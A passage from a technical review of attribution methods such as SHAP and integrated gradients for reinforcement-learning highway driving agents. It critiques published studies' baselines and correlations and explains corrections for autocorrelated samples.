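The division weights each action equally, which is not always desirable. On a straight road the car may hardly steer, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes trivial corrections a major part of the score. Averaging across actions also hides when an input matters for only some of them. In Engelhardt and colleagues' swimming robot, one input had the largest effect of any input on the first motor and almost none on the second.

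### Adding up groups of inputs

Adding up the credits of related inputs, such as everything about the surrounding vehicles, makes a ranking of 25 inputs easier to read. Completeness still holds, but information is lost. If one agent's attributions are 0.4 for the car ahead and zero for three others, and a second agent's are 0.1 for each of the four, the total is 0.4 for both. If the car ahead gets +0.3 and a car behind gets −0.3, the total is zero. Adding absolute values avoids this cancellation but still hides which vehicle mattered.

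A group can also receive more credit just because it has more inputs. The default highway table has 20 inputs for the four neighbours and 5 for the agent's own car. If every input had a mean absolute credit of 0.01, perhaps from estimation error alone, the total would be 0.20 for the neighbours and 0.05 for the agent's own car.

This can happen even with exact Shapley values. Suppose the agent brakes fully only if another vehicle is present, that vehicle is close, and the agent's own speed is high. Because all three conditions are necessary, each input gets a third of the credit, so the other vehicle's two inputs get two thirds together. If seven inputs described the vehicle and all seven were necessary, they would get seven eighths. One remedy is to treat the vehicle's whole row as a single player and reveal it all at once. The vehicle and the agent's own speed then get half each, however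 many columns the row has.

### Common and rare situations

A plain average over time gives each situation a weight proportional to how often the agent visits it. Most driving is uneventful, so the average mainly describes uneventful driving. Suppose an hour contains three kinds of situation, with these mean absolute credits:

| Situation | Decisions | Own speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 3,500 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
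| Following a slower car | 90 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Emergency braking | 10 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Plain average | 3,600 | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| Average of the three situations | | 0.083 | 0.373 |

Own speed is more than three times as important as the gap in the plain average, but the gap is more than four times as important as own speed when the three situations count equally. Deleting all ten emergency decisions would lower the gap's plain average only from 0.029 to 0.027, so that average would be almost the same for an agent that ignored the gap in emergencies.

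Whether equal weights are better depends on the purpose of the analysis. The plain average correctly describes what drives the output during a typical second, but someone investigating crashes cares more about emergencies. Equal weights also make the result depend on how the analyst defines the situations, and ten emergency decisions may all come from one incident, which would be weak evidence for a figure of 0.80. It is usually best to show the separate rows as well as any average.

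The states an agent visits also depend on how it drives. An agent that keeps long gaps rarely has to brake hard, so its gap input may get a low average attribution even if it would respond to a short gap exactly as a more aggressive agent does.

Engelhardt and colleagues found that an input can be vital even if its average importance score is low. They hid one input at a time from their simulated robots by fixing it at its average value. Some robots fell over without an input that had a fairly low score. The researchers suspect that interactions between inputs are the cause, but an input that matters only in the moments before a fall would produce the same pattern.

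Other methods do not average over time. Saulières describes HIGHLIGHTS, which uses the agent's estimates of future reward to find important moments, then shows a user short sequences around them. Of the works on summarising policies that Saulières surveys, 13 use sequences, 8 use critical states and 6 use SHAP.

### A highway agent seen in three ways

*Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Automated Driving Agent in Highway Simulations* (Bellotti, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2023) combines a timeline of one episode, a table for each decision, and statistics over many episodes, all for the same agent. *The Facets of Edge AI in Automotive* (Lazzaroni, 2024) describes the experiment in detail.

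The agent drove on a three-lane version of the highway simulator with 15 other vehicles, choosing a manoeuvre once a second for up to 80 seconds. For each of eight vehicles, listed by distance, it received seven numbers: presence, two for position, two for speed and two for heading. Its reward was up to 1 for speed and −2 for a collision. The network had an attention layer near its input and further layers that produced a *Q-value* for each manoeuvre, an estimate of the return if the agent makes that manoeuvre now and then continues as usual. After training, it completed 89 per cent of its drives.

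The researchers computed SHAP values for the Q-value of the chosen manoeuvre, using 1,600 observations from 20 training episodes as background data. Each vehicle has one attention weight but seven inputs with separate SHAP values, so to compare the two measures, they gave each vehicle the highest SHAP value among its inputs. This prevents many slightly useful inputs from adding up to a high score, but it ignores all inputs except the highest-scoring one.

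The aggregate analysis covered the successful episodes out of 150 test episodes. The distance along the road to some vehicle was the top input in 76 per cent of decisions, sideways position in 15 per cent and heading in 9 per cent. The top vehicle was most often the second-closest one. Bellotti and colleagues conclude that the distance to this vehicle typically influences the agent's actions most, followed by the distance to the third-closest, and that the agent's own lane becomes relevant during overtaking.

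The vehicle with the highest attention weight also had the highest SHAP value in only 27 per cent of cases.

| Own car excluded | Highest attention weight | Highest SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 31.8 m | 47.9 m |
| Standard deviation of distance | 15.2 m | 25.0 m |
| In the agent's lane | 61% | 46% |

Bellotti and colleagues infer that attention covers the agent's immediate surroundings while the later layers use a wider horizon for decisions, which they call a valuable anticipation capability. The two measures clearly differ, but this explanation is less certain. Free road far ahead raises the expected reward whatever the agent does next, so a distant vehicle could raise all five Q-values and receive a large attribution without affecting the choice of manoeuvre.

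The rule for choosing the top vehicle may widen the difference further. Lazzaroni defines the top vehicle as the one with the highest signed value, so a vehicle that counts strongly against the chosen manoeuvre cannot come first. In one decision that Lazzaroni examines, the agent chose "faster". The closest vehicle had the highest attention weight but counted against going faster, and the second-closest vehicle had the highest SHAP value.

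The statistics also mostly describe one kind of driving. The agent was at its top speed in 85 per cent of the time steps, and it chose "faster" in 60 per cent of its decisions, usually with no effect because it was already at that speed. Speed almost never ranked first among the inputs, and Lazzaroni explains this by the nearly constant speeds on the road. Because speeds varied so little, this result does not show that the agent would ignore an unusually slow car. Leaving out the failed drives was meant to keep bad behaviour from distorting the interpretation, but it also removed the decisions a safety analyst would most want to explain.

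Bellotti and colleagues divided the road around the car into cells and counted how often a vehicle in each cell had the highest attention weight or SHAP value. They then divided each count by the amount of traffic in the cell, so that a cell did not look important merely because it was usually occupied. After this correction, the highest SHAP values were spread more widely across the lanes, while the highest attention weights stayed on vehicles a short way ahead.

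The timeline showed that in the last eight seconds of one episode, the agent alternated between slowing down and speeding up, although its lane was clear. Averages would have hidden this problem. The agent had passed nearly all the traffic, and only two vehicles remained in view, one in each neighbouring lane. In the table for single decisions, the highest credit went to the headings in empty rows, where there was no vehicle. On a straight road, one of the two heading numbers is close to 1 for a real vehicle and 0 in an empty row, so the network had probably learned to use it to tell whether a vehicle was present.

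Other episodes ended similarly. The agent had rarely passed almost all the other cars in training, and Bellotti and colleagues suggest that it got into difficulty because it had no reference vehicle ahead. The aggregate view shows this only as the 9 per cent for heading, which a reader could easily take to mean that the agent uses the direction other cars are pointing.

Timelines can also be misread, because a change in an attribution's sign can look like a change in the input's importance. Engelhardt and colleagues show an input of the swimming robot whose attribution swings from strongly positive to strongly negative within seconds. The input contributed strongly to the motor command throughout, and its attribution changed sign because the command reversed.

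### The cost of explaining every decision

An exact Shapley calculation for the hour of highway driving would need about 120 billion evaluations of the policy (3,600 decisions times 33.5 million subsets), even with a single baseline. Sampling reduces the number, but every decision still needs its own calculation.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, spread the computation across explanations by training networks to predict Shapley values. Their method, FastSVERL, uses one network to estimate the policy's output when some inputs are hidden. They train this network on observations with random inputs masked to predict the probability that the policy gives to an action. Many different situations look identical once masked, so the best prediction is the average of the policy's probabilities across them, which corresponds to conditional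 hiding.

Another network takes a complete situation $s$ and an action $a$, and outputs a credit $\hat\phi_i$ for every input at once. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(v_{s,a}(S) - v_{s,a}(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \hat\phi_i(s,a)\Big)^2\Big]$$

where $v_{s,a}(S)$ is the estimated output when only the inputs in $S$ are visible, and $\varnothing$ means that none are. In other words, the credits of the visible inputs should add up to the change caused by revealing them. The average runs over situations as often as the agent visits them, over all actions equally, and over subsets weighted so that the best solution is the Shapley value. A final correction restores completeness by sharing any remainder equally. If seven inputs should add up to 0.70 but the network's credits total 0.63, each gets an extra 0.01. After training, explaining a decision takes a single pass through the network.

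Beechey and Şimşek tested the method on small grid worlds and versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind, not on driving. In a version of Mastermind with 8 inputs and 53 states, where they could calculate exact values, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. That still allows a typical error of up to 0.1, which could obscure a credit of 0.05 for a braking probability.

In the grid worlds, the amount of training needed grew with the number of states but barely with the number of inputs. In large Mastermind games, it stayed roughly constant. With 24 inputs and at least 43 million states, the two networks needed about 1.1 million and 0.73 million training updates. With 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, they needed about 1.2 million and 0.71 million. Computing exact values was infeasible for these games, so the results show that training converged but not whether the attributions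 were correct.

A variant saves more time by dropping the network for hidden inputs. For each training example, it draws one situation that matches the visible inputs and uses the policy's real output there. A single draw is noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the small Mastermind game, the variant halved total training time and was as accurate as training with exact values for hidden inputs.

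In driving, distances and speeds are continuous, so recorded drives contain few situations that exactly match a given set of visible inputs. Beechey and Şimşek suggest learning a model of which situations occur together. The model may still be less accurate in emergencies, because it is trained on the situations the agent visits, which include thousands of cruising decisions for every few seconds of hard braking.

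## A statistical study of two highway driving agents

Nikodem Pankiewicz and Paweł Kowalczyk, who develop driving software at the automotive company Aptiv, wanted to find out whether they could use statistics on attributions to learn how a driving agent behaves in general. In *Attributation [sic] Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Based Highway Driver*, they trained two agents, let them drive through hours of random traffic, and ran significance tests and correlations on the attributions. Pankiewicz's doctoral thesis, *Prediction model of an autonomous vehicle's behavior, based on Artificial Intelligence methods* (2023), describes the same study with more of the numbers.

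The procedure is easy to copy, and it exposed two real faults. But some of the correlations probably come from the attribution formula and the baseline rather than from anything the agents learned.

### The two agents

The manoeuvre agent chooses among six actions: follow the lane, prepare to change left, prepare to change right, change left, change right, or abort a change. Preparing to change lanes switches on the indicator, which may persuade other drivers to make room. Safety rules remove any manoeuvre that would bring the car too close to another vehicle, and the agent picks from the rest. When it chooses to follow the lane, the acceleration agent controls the speed. The acceleration agent outputs a bell curve, and only the curve's centre depends on the inputs.

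The manoeuvre agent receives 372 numbers and the acceleration agent 162. Both receive their own speed, acceleration and last action, and the *speed-limit ratio*, which is the car's speed divided by its target speed. The target varies between drives, and lies between 15 and 40 metres per second in the simulator that Pankiewicz describes. Both agents also receive the relative position, speed and acceleration of nearby vehicles, the headings and sizes of those vehicles, and a description of the lane markings. The manoeuvre agent also receives its position and movement across the lane, its heading, and two flags that show whether a lane change to the left or right is currently safe.

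The acceleration agent's reward at each step is

$$R = 0.07\,c^2 - 0.02\,a^2 - 0.0001\,|j| - 0.2\,d - 10\,e$$

Here $a$ is the acceleration and $j$ is the jerk, the rate at which the acceleration changes. The speed score $c$ is 1 at the target speed, 0.8 when the car is 20 per cent too slow, and 0.4 when it is 20 per cent too fast. The term $d$ is 1 if the car is closer to the one ahead than the safety rules allow, and $e$ is 1 if it crashes or exceeds 45 metres per second. The penalty per step for following too closely is therefore nearly three times the reward for perfect speed. The reward in the open highway simulator does not include the gap to the car ahead, but this agent had a direct incentive to respond to it.

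The manoeuvre agent earns up to 0.03 per step for speed and 0.07 for driving faster than the traffic in the lane to its right. It loses 0.03 whenever it could safely move right, so cruising at the target speed beside an empty right-hand lane earns nothing overall. It loses 1 for a collision and smaller amounts for braking, switching manoeuvres and driving slower than the traffic on the right.

Both agents trained for more than 30 million steps with *proximal policy optimisation*, a common algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk kept the versions with the highest average reward and checked them on simple scenarios. In one, a slow car blocks the right-hand lane of a three-lane road. Early in training, the manoeuvre agent stayed behind the car. Later it moved to the leftmost lane, and by the end of training it overtook in the middle lane and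 then returned to the right.

### Collecting the attributions

After training, the manoeuvre agent drove for 5 hours and the acceleration agent for 3.5 hours in randomly generated traffic, which gave more than 240,000 simulation steps. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk kept every tenth step to make the samples statistically independent. However, the manoeuvre agent's samples were still only about 0.8 seconds apart on average, which is probably too close for them to be independent.

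For each sample, they recorded the inputs and the agent's output and calculated integrated gradients. The baseline was an empty three-lane motorway, with the agent's car driving at the speed limit without accelerating. Unlike a table of zeros, this situation could occur. The attributions therefore explain why the agent acted differently than it would on an empty road at the speed limit.

Before testing, Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk added up the credits for each property across all vehicles, so the positions of every nearby car went into one total. This total shows that positions mattered but, as they acknowledge, it can't distinguish the car ahead from one two lanes away. *How to Learn from Risk* (2022), which uses integrated gradients to explain a driving agent's estimate of risk, instead adds up the credits for all the properties of each car. This shows which car mattered but not whether its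 speed or its position was responsible.

### What each test asks

A *t-test* compares an average with a fixed value, taking into account how much the samples vary and how many there are. For each input or group of inputs, and separately for each manoeuvre, the null hypothesis was that the average credit is 0.03. The alternative was that it is higher. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{m - 0.03}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

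where $m$ is the average credit, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of samples. A large positive $t$ gives a small p-value, and the cut-off was 0.05.

Testing against 0.03 instead of zero helps keep negligible credits from passing, but the reason for choosing 0.03 is less clear. When a reviewer asked where the study's constants came from, Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk replied that their thresholds followed the documentation of Minitab, their statistics software. But such documentation is hardly a basis for deciding how much credit matters to a driving policy. The test is also one-sided, so an input with a large negative average credit would fail it.

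For inputs that passed, *Welch's analysis of variance* tested whether the average credit was the same in all six manoeuvres. It compares the differences between the manoeuvres' averages with those expected by chance, and it allows credit to vary more in some manoeuvres than in others. A significant result means that at least one manoeuvre's average differs from the rest. The *Games–Howell* procedure then compares every pair of manoeuvres to find which ones differ. It corrects for the number of pairs but not for the number of inputs tested.

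Pankiewicz gives the full result for the speed-limit ratio. Averages that share a letter do not differ significantly.

| Manoeuvre | Samples | Average credit to the speed-limit ratio | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change left | 202 | 0.2515 | A |
| Prepare to change left | 7,226 | 0.0747 | B |
| Change right | 162 | 0.0216 | C |
| Abort | 911 | 0.0095 | C |
| Follow lane | 9,519 | 0.0023 | D |
| Prepare to change right | 4,070 | 0.0007 | E |

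Only the two leftward manoeuvres have averages above 0.03. "Follow lane" and "prepare to change right" differ significantly, but only by 0.0016, about a twentieth of the study's threshold.

The sample counts alone, without the attributions, show that the agent had an indicator on about half the time. It was preparing to change lanes in 51 per cent of the samples and actually changing lanes in fewer than 2 per cent. The reward may have encouraged this, since it does not penalise needless signalling and other drivers sometimes make room for a car that signals.

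Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk used correlations to test whether the credit given to an input rises or falls with the values of the inputs. They called a correlation weak if its absolute value was below 0.4, moderate from 0.4 to 0.8, and strong above 0.8. They computed each correlation over all drives together, whereas Benabdelouahad and colleagues now recommend computing it within each drive first.

For the acceleration agent, a reviewer suggested adding *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

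$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the probability that the two quantities take the values $x$ and $y$ together, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are their separate probabilities. For continuous quantities such as speed, an integral replaces the sum. Mutual information is zero only if the quantities are independent, so it can also detect a relation that rises and then falls. However, it is never negative, so it cannot show whether an input favours braking or accelerating.

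### What the manoeuvre agent's attributions showed

The car's sideways distance from the centre of its lane received much more credit during lane changes than during other manoeuvres. When the agent followed its lane or aborted a change, nearly all the credits were about zero. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk take this as proof that the network works as intended, at least in this respect.

The baseline weakens that conclusion, because the baseline car was presumably in the centre of its lane. A car following its lane is also near the centre, so its sideways position gets almost no credit, however strongly the policy responds to it. During a lane change, the car moves away from the centre, and its sideways position can get a large credit under the same policy. Aborted changes could be a counterexample, since the car should be off-centre there too. But the abort samples outnumber the lane changes by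 more than two to one, and the agent may often have chosen "abort" when the car was already back near the centre.

The speed-limit ratio received the most credit when the agent changed left or prepared to, which makes sense because moving left usually lets a slow car overtake and reach its target speed. But the baseline probably exaggerates the contrast with other manoeuvres, because on an empty road at the legal speed a trained agent has no reason to move left and good reasons to stay in its lane or move right. If the probability of "follow lane" rises from 0.95 at the baseline to 0.97, there is only 0.02 to divide among the inputs, whereas if "change left" rises from 0.01 to 0.80, there is 0.79. These figures are invented, since the study does not give the baseline probabilities. Some of the differences in the table may therefore reflect how unusual each manoeuvre is on an empty road. Reporting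 each input's share of the total credit would help to separate this effect from differences in how much each input matters.

The finding Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk emphasize most is about following the lane. As the car went faster, its speed received less attribution and the speed-limit ratio received more. They compare this to human drivers, who first focus on gaining speed and then start checking whether they are within the limit.

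The numbers behind this are weak. The two correlation tables cover only the credit to the speed-limit ratio, so they contain no figure for the falling credit to speed, which rests on scatterplots. For the ratio, the tables include these values:

| Correlation of the credit to the speed-limit ratio with | Follow lane, Pearson | Follow lane, Spearman | Change left, Pearson | Change left, Spearman |
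|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own speed | 0.024 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.114 |
| Speed-limit ratio | −0.125 | −0.003 | −0.071 | −0.107 |
| Sideways speed | 0.002 | 0.014 | −0.915 | −0.706 |
| Heading relative to the lane | 0.002 | 0.012 | −0.893 | −0.696 |

The claim that the ratio's credit grows with speed depends on a Spearman correlation of 0.065, which is very weak by the study's convention. The correlation is highly statistically significant if it comes from the 9,519 "follow lane" samples, but speed accounts for only about 0.4 per cent of the variation in the credit's ranks. The credit also does not tend to rise with the ratio.

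The strongest correlations in the tables are for lane changes, where the credit given to the ratio falls steeply as sideways speed, heading and sideways position increase. Those three inputs change together as a car crosses into the next lane, so the three correlations probably reflect a single pattern, which Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk do not try to explain. For changes to the left, the pattern is based on only 202 samples, and several of those may come from the same lane change.

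### What the acceleration agent's attributions showed

When the acceleration agent braked, the positions of other vehicles tended to receive more credit, as one would hope for in a safe driver. By completeness, the credits must add up to the chosen acceleration minus the acceleration on the empty road, so when the agent brakes harder, this difference grows and some inputs must receive credit for it. The result is informative because much of that credit went to positions, with credits of up to about 0.5, instead of to the agent's own state.

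The agent's current acceleration received more credit when the agent chose a higher acceleration. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk welcomed this moderate correlation but thought the credits should have been larger. The credits in their plot reach only about 0.014, so this input hardly affected the output relative to the baseline.

Mutual information gave a very different ranking. The current acceleration had the highest mutual information with the chosen action, at 1.66, followed by the previous action at 1.07. Among the attributions, the one for other vehicles' acceleration ranked highest at 0.62, and the one for their positions had 0.20.

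The top two values are easy to explain even if the agent relies on neither input. Acceleration usually changes gradually, so the car's current acceleration predicts its next one, even for an agent that doesn't take acceleration as an input. The values for attributions are also hard to interpret, because completeness already ties attributions to the action.

### Correlations that integrated gradients build in

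The correlations between credits and input values have a more basic problem, which the published study does not discuss. If a policy is a weighted sum of its inputs, the credit to input $i$ is just its weight $w_i$ times its distance from the baseline:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = w_i\,(x_i - x_i')$$

The credit is linear in $x_i$, so its Pearson correlation with the input value is exactly 1 if the weight is positive and exactly −1 if the weight is negative, regardless of the weight's size.

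In two invented policies, speed lowers the probability of some manoeuvre. The weight on speed is −0.002 per metre per second in one and −0.04 in the other, which is twenty times as strong. The legal speed is 30 metres per second.

| Speed (m/s) | Weak policy, baseline 30 m/s | Strong policy, baseline 30 m/s | Strong policy, baseline 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
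| 30 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |

With the legal speed as the baseline, both policies show a perfect negative correlation between speed and the credit assigned to it. The credit shrinks only because the car is getting closer to the baseline. An analyst might wrongly conclude that each agent, in Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk's phrase, "pays less attention" to speed as it approaches the limit, when each policy responds to speed in exactly the same way at 20 and at 30 metres per second.

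The same thing may have happened in the actual study, where the baseline speed was also the legal maximum. With signed credits, a weighted sum could produce both parts of the finding. A negative weight on speed would make its credit fall towards zero, and a positive weight on the speed-limit ratio would make its credit rise towards zero.

But the credits may have been unsigned. In the plots for the acceleration agent, the credit axes start at zero, even though hard braking should produce large negative credits. This suggests that the plots show absolute values, though neither the article nor the thesis mentions taking them. In that case, a weighted sum would make both credits shrink near the legal speed, and the growing credit to the ratio would need another explanation. The evidence for that growth is weak, however, since the correlation is only 0.065.

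Correlations between one input's attribution and another input's value have a related problem. If the policy were a weighted sum of its inputs, the attribution to the speed-limit ratio would correlate with speed exactly as strongly as the ratio itself does. The correlation would then reflect the traffic and the target speeds rather than the policy.

Neither agent is a weighted sum, and departures from the built-in pattern can be informative. When the agent prepared to change left, for example, the credit to the ratio was positive on average and had a Spearman correlation of 0.50 with the ratio's own value. If the car was mostly below its target speed, a weighted sum with a positive average credit would have given a correlation of −1. The policy must therefore respond to the ratio in a more complicated way, perhaps because a very slow car is usually stuck in a queue, where changing lanes gains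 little.

The baseline may also explain a result that the thesis describes as contradicting intuition. Pankiewicz reports that the flag for a safe change to the left received more credit when the agent changed right, and the flag for the right received more when it changed left. The safety rules allow a change to the left only when it is safe, so the left flag is always "safe" when the agent changes left. If the baseline car is in the middle lane of the empty road, both flags are "safe" in the baseline too. The left flag then equals its baseline value in every change to the left and gets exactly zero credit, however much the policy depends on it. In a change to the right, the left flag can be "unsafe" and can receive credit. The same reasoning applies to the right flag with the directions swapped.

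### A rerun that could settle the question

The simplest check would keep the same trained policy and samples, move the baseline to a low speed, such as 15 metres per second, with the speed-limit ratio adjusted to match, and then look at the size of the credits. If speed has a constant effect, its credit will now grow as the car goes faster, as in the last column of the example, which would show that the original decline came from the choice of baseline. If the policy instead stops responding to speed near the limit, the credit will grow at first and then level off. In the example, a policy that ignored changes above 25 metres per second would have −0.20 in the last row instead of −0.40.

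The sign of the correlation alone would not be enough. With signed credits, a weighted sum gives the same correlation for every baseline, because changing the baseline only adds a constant to all the credits.

Another check is to remove the multiplication. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documents a setting for this in the software library that the study used. The result is the average gradient between the baseline and the actual input. For a weighted sum, this average is the same at every speed, so any trend would have to come from the policy. The average still depends on the baseline, so it would be best to run this check with several baselines too.

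*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) discusses the assumptions behind several common baselines for image classifiers. Baselines for driving agents also carry assumptions. With the all-zero baseline of *How to Learn from Risk*, for instance, a car directly alongside could get no credit for its relative position, even though a lane change is most dangerous then. A new baseline would carry its own assumptions, so it would not produce the one correct set of credits for the Aptiv agents. But a trend that reverses when the baseline changes is poor evidence about what the agent attends to at different speeds. Changing the speed input directly and observing the output would be better evidence.

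### Comparison with what experts expected

Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk judged their results by whether they matched human intuition, which they based on the views of five experts from their own team at Aptiv. The team had spent four years developing the driving module. They had considered tracking drivers' eye movements as a more objective standard, but a neighbouring team's experience discouraged them, and they left it for future work.

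They made the comparison in two directions. In one, they looked for strong patterns and asked whether a human driver might behave similarly. This test is easy to pass because many patterns can be given a plausible explanation. For example, if speed had received more attribution near the limit, they could have said that careful drivers watch their speedometer most closely there.

The other direction is more demanding because it starts with an expectation that the data can contradict. The team expected the attribution to other vehicles' positions to correlate strongly with the agent's own speed, because a driver needs a longer gap at higher speed, but the correlation was weak. They also expected other vehicles' positions to matter more at higher speed during lane changes, but found a negative correlation.

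An agent could adjust its following distance to its speed well and still produce a weak correlation, so these results don't show that the agent drives badly. The credits combine all nearby vehicles, and cars far behind may outweigh the one in front. The correlation also depends on how traffic density varies with speed and on how far each position is from its value on the empty road.

Agreement with the experts has similar limits. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk consider an agent that scores well on driving measures but whose attributions look wrong. They suggest that either the measures are badly chosen or the agent has found relations that are correct but not obvious to people. The attributions alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

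### Two faults in the software

The study's most convincing results are the two programming errors it uncovered. One appeared in the scatterplots of attributions against input values, where the car's sideways position ran from −2 to 0 instead of −1 to 1. The function that scaled the inputs was wrong, and Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk corrected it and repeated the experiment. A plain histogram of each input would have revealed the error without any attributions. Still, many teams never draw those histograms, and Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk found the error through their analysis.

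Finding the other fault did require attributions, or at least gradients. A whole block of inputs received zero attribution in every sample. A mistake in the part of the network that joins the input streams stopped gradients from passing through that connection, so the network could not learn from part of the information it received during training. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk report that the agents performed better after the repair, but give no figures.

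An input can receive zero credit everywhere even when its connection is intact. In Liessner and colleagues' speed-limit agent, one distance had no credit because it never moved from its baseline value. In this study the inputs did vary, which made a fault much more likely, and reading the code confirmed it. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk add that their method was not designed to find blocked gradients and that better tools exist for this.

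These discoveries are more reliable than the findings about driving style because they do not depend on interpreting a correlation. Each raised a specific suspicion that the programmers could check in the code.

### What the study left unexplained

Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk write that knowing which inputs a decision is based on does not explain why the agent makes it, and that the problem of explaining reinforcement learning remains unsolved. Suppose the gap to the car ahead receives most of the credit for braking. The agent may have learned that short gaps lead to crashes, or only that they trigger the penalty of 0.2 per step. The attributions could be identical in both cases.

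Random traffic also made the acceleration agent's plots hard to interpret. They contained at least three distinct patterns, as if the agent followed a different rule in different circumstances. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk could not tell what separated the patterns, because the number of lanes, traffic density and other drivers' behaviour all varied at once. They suggest preparing a set of non-random scenarios to find out. For example, one could keep the road and the agent's speed the same and vary only whether the car ahead brakes, then repeat the series with a vehicle in the next lane. If one of the patterns appeared only when that lane was occupied, its cause would be much easier to identify.

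## How much independent evidence a long drive contains

A car following a lorry will probably still be following it a second later. In that time, the car's speed can change by only a few metres per second and the lorry stays in view. The network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so its attributions also change little. If an analyst records them every 1.3 seconds, half a minute behind the lorry adds 23 rows to the table, but they all describe one situation.

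An ordinary t-test treats those rows as 23 separate pieces of evidence. It relies on the *standard error*, the typical distance between a sample's mean and the true mean. For independent observations, this equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. Counting the same situation 23 times barely changes the mean but makes the standard error too small, so the p-value is also too small, often by a large factor.

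### Effective sample size

*Autocorrelation* is the correlation between a series and a copy of itself shifted by some number of samples. Let $r$ be the correlation between consecutive values. In the simplest model, each value's deviation from the mean is $r$ times the previous deviation plus independent noise, so values $k$ samples apart have correlation $r^k$.

The variance of a mean includes a contribution from every pair of samples. For independent samples, only the pairing of each sample with itself counts. In a correlated series, each sample also brings in its neighbours on both sides, which multiplies the variance by

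$$1 + 2\,(r + r^2 + r^3 + \cdots) = \frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

*T-statistic for Autoregressive process* (2018) derives this factor, along with a correction for short series. Dividing the number of samples $n$ by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would fix the mean equally well:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

The number of samples needed rises steeply with $r$. In an example from *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025), 2,000 effective observations require 3,000 samples when $r$ is 0.2 and 18,000 when $r$ is 0.8.

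A five-hour drive sampled every 1.3 seconds gives about 14,000 samples. If the correlation decays exponentially with a time constant of 5 seconds, it falls to 37 per cent after 5 seconds and to 14 per cent after 10. Then $r = e^{-1.3/5} \approx 0.77$, and the effective sample size is about 1,800. The standard errors should be about 2.8 times as large as the usual formula gives.

This correction reduces a t-statistic of 4 to 1.4 and raises its p-value from about 0.00006 to 0.15. Without the correction, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level will reject a true null hypothesis in about 48 per cent of such drives instead of 5 per cent.

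Recording more often does not help much:

| Time between samples | Samples in five hours | Correlation of neighbours | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 s | 138,000 | 0.97 | 1,800 |
| 1.3 s | 14,000 | 0.77 | 1,800 |
| 5 s | 3,600 | 0.37 | 1,660 |
| 15 s | 1,200 | 0.05 | 1,090 |

With frequent sampling, the effective sample size is roughly the length of the drive divided by twice the time constant, here 18,000 / 10 = 1,800. Keeping only every tenth step, as in the highway study, removes redundant rows but does not make the rest independent if the correlation lasts 5 seconds. Samples 15 seconds apart would be nearly independent but would lose about 40 per cent of the information, so it is better to keep all the samples and correct the standard error.

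### Measuring how long the correlation lasts

The 5-second time constant is an assumption, and the number of effective observations depends heavily on it. With a time constant of 1 second, the same drive would contain about 7,900 effective observations. With 20 seconds, it would contain about 450, and standard errors would be 5.5 times too small without a correction.

The remedy is to estimate the autocorrelation $\rho_k$ at each shift $k$ from the recorded attributions themselves. *AGB Atmospheres in Binary Environments* (2026), an astrophysics paper that needs error bars for averages over simulated stars, gives a convenient procedure:

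$$\rho_k = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n-k}(\phi_t - \bar\phi)(\phi_{t+k} - \bar\phi)}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(\phi_t - \bar\phi)^2}, \qquad \tau = 1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{M}\rho_k, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\tau}$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the credit given to one input at sample $t$, and $\bar\phi$ is its mean. This version doesn't assume that the correlation decays exponentially. At long shifts the estimated correlations are mostly noise, so the sum stops at the smallest $M$ that exceeds $5\tau$. In the five-hour example, $\tau$ is about 7.7 samples, so the sum stops at $M = 39$ samples, or about 50 seconds.

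*A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) uses a similar formula for simulations of fluid flow, but only after discarding the part of each run before the flow settles. A traffic simulator may need the same step, because newly placed cars can take a while to form ordinary traffic.

Each input needs its own estimate of $\tau$. The attribution to the car's own speed may drift over a minute, while the attribution to a neighbouring car's sideways speed appears and disappears within seconds. The astrophysics paper computes $\tau$ for several related quantities and uses the largest, which is a sensible precaution here too.

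It also treats the estimate as unreliable if the series is shorter than $50\tau$, which in the example is more than eight minutes of continuous driving. The default highway episode lasts at most 40 seconds, and the recorded scenes that Benabdelouahad and colleagues use last 8 seconds, so both are much shorter than that.

Short episodes have another complication. The number of lanes, the traffic density and the target speed often stay fixed for a whole episode, so some of the correlation within it never decays. If any two samples from the same episode correlate at $c$, and each episode has $m$ samples, then

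$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,c}$$

Suppose the five hours consist of 100 three-minute episodes with 140 samples each, and $c$ is 0.2. The 14,000 samples carry about as much information as 490 independent samples. However often the analyst samples an episode, it can't contribute more than the equivalent of $1/c = 5$ independent samples, so learning much more requires more episodes.

### Treating the episode as the unit of evidence

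If every episode starts with fresh random traffic, the episodes are independent, no matter how strongly the moments within each one are correlated. An analyst can then estimate the uncertainty from the differences between episodes, without measuring autocorrelation.

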